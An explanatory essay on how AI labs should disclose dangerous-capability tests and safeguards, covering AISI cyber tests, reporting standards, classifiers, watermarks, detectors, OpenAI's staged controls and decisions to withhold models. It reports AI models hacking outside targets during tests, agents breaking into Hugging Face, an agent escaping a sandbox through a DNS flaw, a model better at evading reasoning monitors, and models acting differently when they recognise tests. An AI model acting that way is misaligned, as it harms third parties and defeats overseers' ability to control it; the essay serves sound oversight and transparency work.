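Customers get the released version with its classifiers on, and most never ask it to hack anything. Without the test conditions, the result becomes "GPT-6 Astra attacks other people's software 29.2% of the time", and a customer might expect the product to do so in nearly a third of its tasks. To estimate the product's rate, a reader would need a second result from the same test with the standard safeguards on.

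Headlines and short summaries can easily omit the test conditions. Help Net Security's article explains them, but the headline mentions neither the simulation nor the classifiers. AISI's own one-line summary on its website mentions the simulation but not the classifiers. The term "pre-mitigation" would not be quite right either, because switching off classifiers does not remove a model's refusal training.

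The result should also be taken seriously despite the test conditions. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated outside targets. AISI considers the simulation the main limitation, since a model that detects it may behave differently. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in earlier AISI tests, in July, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately connected those models to the internet with their classifiers off.

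An OpenAI spokesperson said of the July incident that the tests had "reduced safeguards, under conditions that do not reflect ordinary use", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). That is a fair point about the product, but it would not reassure the people whose systems the models targeted. A model that only staff and testers can use may also ordinarily run with reduced safeguards.

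Help Net Security gives the percentages but not the number of runs, which also affects how reliable they are. For example, 14 successes in 48 runs and 140 in 480 would both give 29.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 18% to 43% for 48 runs and 25% to 33% for 480.

### The Zero Energy test

AISI published another test on 1 December, and its results need several qualifications. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but Mathur does not say how many attempts it made. Even 12 successes out of 12 leave some uncertainty,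 since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack: the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, one Windows security feature did not work in the simulation, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. Other conditions made the result an underestimate. AISI said that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human helper could improve performance.

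Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* used the fastest run for its headline, but the median run took 15.4 hours. Both times are accurate, and a security team might care more about the fastest, but readers should know which one the headline uses. The article mentions the missing guardrails only near the end.

OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks earlier. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, the company replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards. That helps readers understand how the versions differ, but a result on the same network with those safeguards in place would have helped more.

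### What STREAM and Evaluation Cards ask for

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 outside experts and published it in August 2025. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement for half credit and a fuller one for full credit.

For each test, developers should say which version they used, whether it was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. If they tested only an earlier version, they should estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released model. They should also say whether and how hard they tried to get past the safeguards, and whether refusals affected the score. The standard also covers tools, prompts, computing limits, the number of runs, and statistical uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues think developers should ideally test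 with and without safeguards. Developers that did not test under different conditions should say so.

Under the STREAM standard, only information in the model report counts toward a lab's score, so readers would not have to search several documents. But a lab can score well with a bad test if it describes the test fully, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. They wrote it for reports on released models, though a lab with an unreleased model could follow nearly all of it and add that no product version exists yet.

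Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven of the 23 criteria in their comparison were not met by any report, including the one on full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities. On its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while the Gemini 2.5 Pro report did so for at most 5 of 19 on any test. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard, though they sent the companies their assessments for comment. They chose some of the most detailed reports available, so typical reporting was probably worse.

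*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathers published results into a public database and marks what is missing, rather than asking each lab to fill in another form. The database covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. Each card shows whether someone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. Readers can choose a technical view or a plain-language summary. The cards also trace a headline score to the exact part of a test behind it. For example, "GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH" is traced to MATH-500, a particular version of that test.

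Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, which is a good reason to say who ran a test. The database relies partly on scraped leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may exist in reports it does not include.

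The cards give no grades and set no pass mark. Their check for whether a test is repeatable covers settings such as the maximum length of an answer, but not which safeguards were on, so Models A and B could both pass it without anyone learning why their scores matched.

### Whether the figures alarm the public or help attackers

Reporting pre-mitigation results can help defenders, though a lab might object that it will frighten people about a product that does not behave that way. The headlines about Astra show that this can happen, but some of the alarm over Zero Energy was useful. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre used the result to urge organisations to disconnect systems that did not need internet access and to fix weaknesses within hours. He also said it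 was not proof that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A post-mitigation result alone could not have given defenders this warning.

OpenAI itself accepted some risk of causing alarm when it published its August warning about Astra, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it wanted to be transparent with the public and security specialists.

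The worry about attackers is more serious, because someone choosing between A and B would learn from the 40% that B's safeguards are the ones worth attacking. But they would not learn how to get past those safeguards or do the harmful task, and a lab that has just announced a major proof has already shown that its model is worth stealing. The details of a test can be much more dangerous than its score. STREAM lets developers leave those details out if they give them to an independent body that vouches for the report.

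Bowen and colleagues would require companies to give both sets of results to approved government bodies and, at a minimum, to tell the public whether the model exceeds a danger threshold the company set in advance. Even this minimum would distinguish the two invented models if the threshold were 30%, since only B would exceed it without safeguards.

A fuller statement can still be short, and putting the conditions next to the number makes them harder for a journalist to leave out. B's lab could write: "Our staff tested the March checkpoint once on each of 100 tasks. It completed 40 with all safeguards off and 2 with the safeguards we plan to ship. The product will use a later checkpoint, which we have not tested." Readers could then see that the 2% comes from only two successes, and that the true rate on similar tasks might be as high as 7%.

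## Describing safeguards so that a reader can check them

A lab that reports a test "with the safeguards we plan to ship" still has to explain what those safeguards are. Labs often do so with a sentence like this one, which could easily appear in the paper on the unreleased video generator:

> The model includes robust safeguards against harmful content.

Nobody could ever show that this sentence is false. "Robust" has no threshold, "harmful content" could mean pornography or bomb-making instructions, and "includes" leaves open whether anything is running today. A usable description gives six facts:

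- what the safeguard does
- which harm it addresses
- which version of the model and which stage of release it covers
- whether it is working now, planned, or present only in the product
- how the lab tested it, and the result
- its known failures

With those facts, the lab could write:

> Since 3 November, a classifier has checked every prompt that our 30 employees give the October checkpoint and every finished clip it produces. It blocks sexual content showing real people. Four colleagues who had not built it wrote 400 prompts to get past it, and 12 worked, 9 of them in languages other than English. The classifier also blocked 21 of 1,000 harmless prompts. We have not tested it with uploaded photographs. The product will add a watermark, which the clips on this page do not have.

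These sentences are useful because any of them could be proved wrong. An employee could object that the classifier was off for a week, and someone with preview access could try the same trick in Portuguese. The new version also makes the lab look worse, which may be why labs prefer the old one. Readers can correct for this by treating a description that lists no known failures as less informative, not as evidence of a better safeguard.

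The fourth fact, whether a safeguard is working or planned, is the easiest for labs to blur. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offered some initial guidelines for them. Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced. Both statements can be true, since a company can start a process long before it finishes a convincing safety case. But someone who read only the second might assume that OpenAI had already finished safety cases.

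OpenAI did better at disclosing known failures in the system card for its GPT-6.2 models. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the card's disclosure that OpenAI adjusted when both models refuse risky requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions.) OpenAI also admitted that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning. This admission matters more to anyone judging OpenAI's other claims, because the company relies on those monitors at every stage.

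### Data filtering

A lab filters training data by running a classifier or a blocklist over it and removing whatever gets flagged. Readers can learn very little about what remains from the number of items removed, which is the obvious figure to publish.

Suppose a lab has 200 million images, of which 200,000 are violent. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The lab can truthfully announce that it removed about 2.2 million images, but nearly 2 million of them were harmless, and 10,000 violent images remain in the data. Checking a random sample of the remaining data wouldn't help much, because only about one image in 20,000 is violent and a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The lab needs a separate set of images that people have labelled, so it can report how many of the violent ones the filter missed.

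Readers care about how the model trained on the filtered data behaves, and even a good miss rate describes only the filter. OpenAI's image generator GLIDE is an early example of a lab testing both. For *GLIDE* (2021), Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues filtered several hundred million image-caption pairs to remove people, violent objects and some hate symbols, which left about 67 million pairs. They trained a smaller model, GLIDE (filtered), on these and released it, but kept the full model private.

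The model card for GLIDE (filtered) listed problems that the filtering had not solved. The model drew different toys for boys and for girls, although its training data included almost no images of people. It tended to draw churches when asked for "a religious place". The filter for hate symbols covered only two, the swastika and the Confederate flag, so the model might still produce others. These statements are easy to check, since anyone could download the model and type in the prompts.

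But the paper's most impressive pictures came from the full model, which had 3.5 billion parameters, compared with the filtered model's 300 million, and was trained on data that had not gone through these filters. A reader who saw the pictures and then read about the filtering could easily assume that the filtered model made them. One sentence next to the pictures saying which model made them would prevent this.

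### Prompt and output classifiers

Prompt classifiers and output classifiers miss different things. For example, an innocent prompt can produce a sexual image, and a user can split a request for malware into pieces that each look harmless.

For either kind, the lab should report the share of harmful items it blocks and the share of harmless items it blocks by mistake. It needs both because a classifier can get a perfect score on the first by blocking everything, or on the second by blocking nothing. A third figure, the success rate of attackers who adapt when they fail, shows how well the classifier withstands deliberate attacks.

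OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives a figure of this third kind. In adversarial distillation, someone trains a second model on a frontier model's outputs without permission. The second model may end up with similar abilities and none of the safeguards. The frontier model's hidden reasoning is especially valuable for this training. OpenAI had automated attackers try to recover the reasoning behind the model's answer to an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones.

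This is far better than just announcing stronger protections, because the reader learns the harm, the two versions, the type of attacker and the result. But OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together, so the drop could come mostly from either. Testing the old model with the new safeguards, and the new model with the old ones, would separate the two effects. One technique might also work quite often even though the average is 0.2%.

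The 0.2% figure also covers only one route to copying the model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI points out in the same post that a second model might learn hacking skills from harmless answers about coding, which the user is supposed to see. A hurried reader could mistake 0.2% for the chance that somebody manages to copy those abilities.

### Watermarks

A watermark is useful only with a detector that recognises its pattern. Some labs also attach a signed label to the file, but the label is easier to lose because a screenshot doesn't copy it.

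A watermark test is useful if it gives the share of marked files that the detector still recognises after each edit people make, such as compressing a clip, cropping it, or filming it off a screen. The share recognised among fresh files means little, because a lab will usually find its own watermark in nearly all of them. The lab also has to give the share of unmarked files that the detector flags by mistake. It has to measure both shares at the same detector setting, because it can always recognise more damaged marks by making the detector less strict.

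A claim like "all outputs carry a watermark" also needs the other facts on the list. It might cover only the future product's outputs and not the 40 clips on the project page. It might be true only while the lab runs the generator itself, since people with the weights can often switch the watermark off. Readers also need to know who can use the detector. If only the lab can, nobody outside it can test the claim, and a journalist with a suspicious clip has to ask the lab to check it.

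The EU's marking rules give labs a legal reason to measure all this. However, a watermark can identify only the generators that use it, so a clip without one may be real or come from another generator.

### Detectors for synthetic audio

A synthetic-media detector looks for traces that a generator leaves unintentionally. Google researchers reported such detectors with two speech generators. *AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) presented a system that continues a few seconds of speech in the same voice. Human listeners told its continuations from real ones 51.2% of the time, close to chance, while a simple classifier did so with 98.6% accuracy. *SoundStorm* (Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues, 2023), which presented a much faster system, reported 98.5% with the same classifier and gave this as a reason to think the new system added little risk.

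These results were worth publishing because they showed that speech can fool people and still be easy for software to recognise. But a radio station can't use them to predict what will happen if it runs such a detector on everything listeners send in.

Suppose the detector correctly classifies 98.5% of both synthetic and real clips, and the station receives 10,000 clips, of which 1% are synthetic. The detector flags about 99 of the 100 synthetic clips and about 149 of the 9,900 real ones. Only 40% of the roughly 247 flagged clips are synthetic, so someone whose clip is flagged is more likely to have sent a real one.

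In general, if a share p of clips is synthetic, the detector catches a share t of those, and it wrongly flags a share f of real clips, then the share of alarms that are correct is tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). The result depends heavily on p:

| Synthetic clips among 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,925 | 75 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 985 | 135 | 88% |
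| 100 | about 99 | about 149 | 40% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 150 | 6% |

Researchers often test on sets that are half real and half synthetic, where accuracy and the share of alarms that are correct come out the same, so the two are easy to confuse. Accuracy is also a poor measure when fakes are rare. At the radio station, a detector that called every clip real would catch no fakes and still be 99% accurate, which is higher than 98.5%.

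A lab should therefore report t and f separately, and f matters more when fakes are rare. For 90% of the station's alarms to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about 0.11% of real clips, a much harder target than 1.5%.

The 98.5% also came from a detector trained for one family of generators. By 2025 there was good evidence that detectors do much worse on the fakes people encounter in practice. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested openly available detectors on material that circulated on social media or was submitted to a detection website during 2024. For audio, the standard measure of how well a detector ranks fakes above real clips was 48% lower than on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

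Everything in that collection predates the voice generators of 2026, so a lab that announces one now can't rely on these figures, let alone the ones from 2022 and 2023. It has to test on its own model's output, on noisy recordings and phone calls, and on real speech in the languages it expects to encounter.

A developer may not find many ready-made safety tests for audio or video. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 safety evaluations published between 2018 and December 2023. The vast majority tested only text, and few or none tested audio or video. The collection is now almost three years old and was limited to publications in English, so the shortage it found is a better excuse for thin safety sections in older audio papers than in new ones.

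### Restricted access

Labs tend to describe restricted access in half a sentence. "Available to a small group of trusted testers" could mean five people who can type prompts or 500 who can download the weights. A useful description gives the number of people, how the lab chose them, what they can do with the model, whether the lab logs their use, and how fast it can revoke their access.

It's harder to show that a restriction works. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI counts among its protections against attackers two programmes that give vetted users more capable models, Daybreak for cyber defence and Rosalind for the life sciences. Such a programme protects the public only if the vetting turns away people who would misuse the models. Relevant figures would be the share of applicants the company rejected and the number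 of approved accounts it later closed for misuse.

An access list also restricts only who can use the model, not which systems the model can reach. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the research prototype among them was not available to the public. A lab should describe its restrictions on users separately from its restrictions on the model, because the former can work while the latter fail.

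### What surveys of model cards have found

Two surveys show how far ordinary documentation is from the six facts. Both looked at models on Hugging Face.

*AI Transparency Atlas* sorted the contents of 100 model cards into 11 categories and rated each one as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. It reports that often fewer than half of the cards cover a safety-critical category, but coverage varied widely between these categories. About 65% of the cards had something on safety evaluation and about 60% had something on bias, but only about 20% had anything on interpretability, meaning research into how a model works inside. The bigger problem with safety was that cards often mentioned it but rarely described it in detail.

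The cards were also hard to search. They used 947 different section names, 97 of them for information on how to use the model, so a reader can conclude little from the absence of a "Safeguards" heading. The paper does not explain how the researchers picked the 100 cards or who rated them, and the line between "mentioned" and "detailed" is a matter of judgement. The paper also has a separate scorecard for comparing models, which three language models fill in by majority vote. Only 4 of its 100 points are for a section on risk mitigations.

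*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* counted safety-related words in the cards of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models as of 11 January 2026, using risk categories from a US standards agency. All but two models had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields specific to safety. Words about information security appeared for 288 models, words about chemical, biological and similar weapons for 256, and words about harmful bias for 183. The more popular models in the sample were no better documented than the less popular ones. Documentation varied more by developer, with more safety words in cards from Meta and Google than in those for Alibaba's Qwen models.

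Counting words is a crude method because a card that says "we did not test for biological risks" scores the same as one with ten pages of results. The survey's most useful finding comes from reading the cards, some of which make "non-operational safety claims". For example, a card may warn that a model could generate harmful content without describing the tests, the failures seen, or the kind of attack that makes the problem worse. The paper gives no count of these claims, so it's unclear whether they make up most safety sections or just a noticeable share.

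The 65% and 75.2% figures measure different things, so they don't show that cards improved. Neither survey covers unreleased models, which usually have no card. In both surveys, most cards mention safety, but few include anything a reader could test.

### OpenAI's description by stage

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, explains unusually well which stage each safeguard covers, one of the six questions. It names four layers of protection: alignment, security and sandboxing, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring with a response. OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages, and a model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage.

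| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In sandboxes without live internet | Isolation and monitoring | Almost nothing directly |
| Internal deployment | Outside the sandbox, with access to the internet, Slack and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring | Little, until a system card or an outside report appears |
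| External deployment | In public products | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of accounts | The product's behaviour, the system card and outside tests |

OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, and that the Hugging Face incident showed why sandboxing alone isn't enough. Readers can check the background to the second statement in METR's and Redwood Research's own reports on the incident. One reason the post gives for strict controls on research also bears on capability announcements. As 日本時事新聞 reports, researchers sometimes use much bigger set-ups than any customer will, such as the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem.

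The post's most precise claim is that a system called Control Room stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. The stop acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written an off switch. The output also stops if Control Room fails. OpenAI attributes the delay to a stored copy of the model's permission to run, and says it is working to reduce the delay to zero. Outsiders can't time the stop, but an auditor with access could do so in a minute.

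Readers could still draw the wrong conclusion from the 35 seconds. On 20 September, an agent in a training task sent a question to an external chatbot through a flaw in the network's DNS settings (DNS is the system that matches internet names to addresses). Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it 3 minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. What matters to anyone affected is the time from the model's first unwanted action to the stop, and in September people spent nearly all of that time deciding what to do. OpenAI has since said that work stops automatically when monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet. If that works, the time to stop should now be much shorter and depend mainly on how quickly the monitors detect the problem.

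It would also depend on whether they notice at all. Detecting one escape within 15 minutes is encouraging, but a single case doesn't show how often escapes are detected. OpenAI could estimate that rate by staging a known number of escapes and counting how many the monitors catch. It presumably has figures like this already, because it has teams of its strongest models trying to get out of the research system. It could publish the totals without revealing how any attempt worked.

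The scope of the monitoring is also a little unclear. OpenAI writes that it monitors frontier models "across most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal ones that use tools. Saying "most" is honest, but a reader would want to know the exceptions.

Alignment will be the hardest layer for outsiders to check, partly because OpenAI itself finds it hard to measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December, looks at models that recognise tests. In a recent study, OpenAI found that models which often reason about what they are expected to do in a test respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, although one might expect the reverse. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The scores therefore seem useful for comparing models, but a lab shouldn't present "ignored the warning in 3% of tests" as the rate its staff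 or customers will see.

OpenAI investigates every breach of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it outside the company where this is possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. The procedure is sensible, but readers see only the incidents that OpenAI publishes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same month, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The two sides may count incidents differently. If OpenAI published a running total and its definition of an incident, readers could compare the counts.

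Outside assessors may soon be able to verify some of what the public can't. Two days before the post, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess four claims. Two of the claims are very close to what a reader of the November post would want to know: whether models have tried to subvert controls during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

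In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

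Apollo's terms for publication are better than its terms for access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. If Apollo learns something from an employee and can't establish it independently, OpenAI must formally confirm it before Apollo can publish it. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to do so.

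## Deciding what to withhold

Labs have legitimate reasons to withhold some facts, because a good description of a safeguard includes its known failures, and an attacker could use some of them. But labs decide separately whether to withhold the model, technical details such as its code and training data, and the safety disclosure, and people often confuse these decisions.

A reason to withhold one thing may not justify withholding another. If a lab thinks its model is too dangerous to release, it has grounds for keeping the weights and perhaps the training method secret. It has much weaker grounds for hiding the danger, since the public has more need to know about a dangerous model than a harmless one. A lab can also present its science and leave out the harms. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, notes that DeepMind did not mention ethics when it first presented WaveNet, a model that generates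 very realistic speech.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model, and its reasons for withholding the rest. OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or automate spam. It also acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it would only gain time, and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It promised to discuss the decision publicly again in six months.

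Readers could also judge how good the model was. OpenAI admitted to hand-picking the samples in its post and estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on familiar topics. According to Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, the company also published hundreds of raw samples and stated how many tries each showcase sample had taken.

Critics accused OpenAI of withholding the model to get attention. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they not publish before a set time. One critic, Matt Gardner, complained that journalists had seen the large model while no researcher he knew of had. Many headlines then called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI replied that it had not known the model to be dangerous but couldn't be sure it was safe, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general than about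 this one.

Lowe conceded that outsiders can't know whether OpenAI mainly wanted influence and money. He believed its stated reasons, partly because he knew the people involved, but argued that the issues deserved serious attention even if OpenAI was chasing publicity.

Readers can't determine a lab's motives, but they can check whether it gave specific reasons for withholding a model, who got access, and whether it kept its promises. OpenAI gave specific reasons for withholding GPT-2, and it published its follow-up in August 2019, as promised. It did worse on access, at least at first, but by May 2019 it was sharing the larger versions with outside researchers. It later published a generic version of the legal agreement it used so that other labs could copy it.

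The publicity also had a drawback. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, found no direct misuse of GPT-2 in the public forums they monitored, but they did find people discussing how to misuse it. They attributed this discussion to media attention, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved showed little technical skill, though the researchers warned that they couldn't easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. A lab that explains why its model is dangerous may therefore prompt some people to consider misusing it. This is a good reason to write a sober announcement and brief researchers as well as journalists, rather than to say nothing.

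It is unclear how much OpenAI achieved by withholding GPT-2. According to The Decoder, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told reporters that the staged release wasn't particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a precedent. By 2024, anyone could train a similar model for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). Willison quotes an essay by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, who compared the problem to financial trading, where people can correctly predict what will happen but get the timing wrong.

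*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a company post described OpenAI's approach to GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked on the release, objected that OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also worried that the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before acting on a concern. Brundage was defending his own work, but his objection is reasonable. OpenAI couldn't have known in February 2019 that little visible misuse would follow, and its caution delayed the full release by only nine months. Anthropic had much stronger evidence of danger than OpenAI did when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

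### Imagen

In 2022 Google withheld its image generator Imagen, releasing no code or public demo, but published most of the science. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) described the model's design, the size of each part, the training settings and the amount of data.

The Imagen researchers gave several reasons for withholding the model. People could use it for harassment and misinformation. Nearly half of its 860 million training images came from LAION-400M, a public collection in which an audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In the researchers' small tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes.

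Some of this was useful to people who would never use Imagen, such as anyone planning to train on LAION-400M. But Saharia and colleagues gave no figures for their bias tests, which they called preliminary. They did give figures for Imagen's weakness at depicting people. Human raters asked which of two images looked more realistic chose Imagen's over a real photograph about 39% of the time, and about 44% of the time when images of people were excluded.

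The reasons don't all support the same decision. Bias is a good reason to keep the model out of products, but researchers who study bias would have benefited from access. If the main worry was misuse, publishing the method made withholding the model less effective, although anyone copying it would still have needed the data and a lot of computing power. Training the main part of Imagen alone took 256 of Google's specialised chips. Saharia and colleagues planned to explore a framework for giving outsiders responsible access but, unlike OpenAI, set no date.

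When OpenAI announced its unit-distance result in May 2026, it withheld the model, most technical details about it, and the safety disclosure.

### Grounds for withholding information

Labs have six main grounds for withholding something, and each leaves a good deal that they can still publish:

| Ground | What may need to stay secret | What the lab can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Helping misuse | Dangerous answers from a weapons test, and the prompts that produced them | The type of harm, the score and the test conditions |
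| Exposing a safeguard's weak points | Working jailbreaks, blocklists and exact thresholds | How many attacks the lab tried and how many worked |
| Security | Unpatched vulnerabilities and details of how the lab protects the weights | That an incident happened, whom it affected, and whether the lab has fixed the cause |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, data sources and the design of a classifier | What the classifier blocks and how often it fails |
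| Privacy | Users' conversations, testers' names and recordings of real voices | Totals, and invented examples of the same kind |
| Unfinished results | Scores that nobody has checked | Which tests are under way and when the lab will report on them |

A safeguard's weak points are the hardest to handle, because an honest account of failures can also help attackers. In the earlier example of a video classifier, the lab disclosed that 9 of the 12 successful attacks were in languages other than English, which an attacker could use. But only 30 employees had access to the model, so outsiders couldn't exploit the weakness yet. If the lab plans to use the same classifier in its product, it can now publish that 12 of 400 attacks worked and mention the languages after fixing the problem.

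Withheld details rarely stay secret for long. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid release strategy for GPT-2, because motivated people could replicate the larger versions from what OpenAI had already published. Attackers who can use a filtered model can also find many weaknesses in the filter by trial and error.

Of the reasons for withholding information, trade secrecy is the easiest to abuse because outsiders can't check the claim. A competitor could learn a lot from a training method but very little from knowing that a filter missed 12 of 400 prompts.

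A useful test is whether the lab would withhold the same fact if it were flattering. If a lab would publish an attack success rate of 1% but calls a rate of 40% sensitive, it is probably withholding the number to avoid embarrassment.

### The dilemma over child safety

In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) ask how model cards can encourage transparency without helping offenders. A card that names a model's child-safety measures helps responsible people choose a well-protected model, and writing it gives the developer a chance to check those measures. But offenders can read the same cards to find out which models lack protection.

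Generating child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States, even to test whether a model can do it. According to Kale and colleagues, developers either test substitute concepts or avoid such tests entirely, so a lab can't publish an ordinary failure rate for this material. It can report which substitutes it tested and how the model did on them.

Most of the cards in Kale and colleagues' audit didn't mention child safety, so offenders currently learn little from a card that omits it. If most labs began to disclose their measures, the few that didn't would stand out, which would make the dilemma worse.

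Even so, silence about missing safeguards probably hurts responsible users more than offenders. Offenders already share ways around safeguards, and because they are willing to break the law, they can find weak models by testing them. Kale and colleagues report that most AI-generated abuse material comes from open-source models, which people can run privately. A school or a hosting company can't legally run the same tests and has to rely on what the developer publishes. Disclosing missing safeguards in a model's card would still save offenders some effort.

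A better solution is to make release depend on the safeguards. Kale and colleagues point out that disclosure works only under this condition, and that developers can currently release models without safeguards. If a lab refuses to release an unprotected model, offenders have no such model to find. This also makes the research stage the safest time to admit that a safeguard is missing, as long as the lab keeps access closed and the weights don't leak.

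The lab doesn't need to publish every detail of its safeguards. It could say publicly whether it filtered known abuse material from the training data, whether it checks prompts and outputs, and how people can report a problem. It could give thresholds and known failures to a child-safety organisation. Kale and colleagues want governments to require developers to disclose whether they filtered their data. They warn that companies may publish vague statements without clear standards, but that very specific requirements could soon be out of date.

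### Between full publication and silence

A lab that can't publish something in full has at least five other options:

| Option | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Marked redactions with reasons | Where something is missing, and why | Readers can't check the reason |
| A public summary of a confidential report | The main findings, as the lab presents them | Readers can't see what the summary leaves out |
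| Disclosure to a regulator | Often nothing, though officials may be able to act | It depends on the regulator's expertise and powers |
| An outside reviewer's statement | The opinion of someone who has seen the evidence | The reviewer may depend on the lab for access or money |
| A dated promise to publish | When more information should arrive | The lab may miss the date |

Marked redactions usually give readers the most information, because the rest of the document stays intact and readers can see how much is missing. A summary is riskier because the lab can leave out an awkward finding without readers being able to tell, so it helps if someone who has read the full report confirms that the summary is fair.

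That person needs some independence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed audits during a staged release, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. This would be better than letting the lab choose, although the lab would still have to agree to the board.

Telling a regulator is most useful when officials can act on the information, for instance by warning other companies about a vulnerability. It doesn't inform the public, so a lab shouldn't cite it as a substitute for a public statement.

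A promise to disclose by a set date works well for unfinished results and vulnerabilities that the lab is still fixing. OpenAI's six-month promise on GPT-2 was easy to check, whereas "future work" sets no deadline. If the lab can't meet the date, it can publish a new date with a short explanation.

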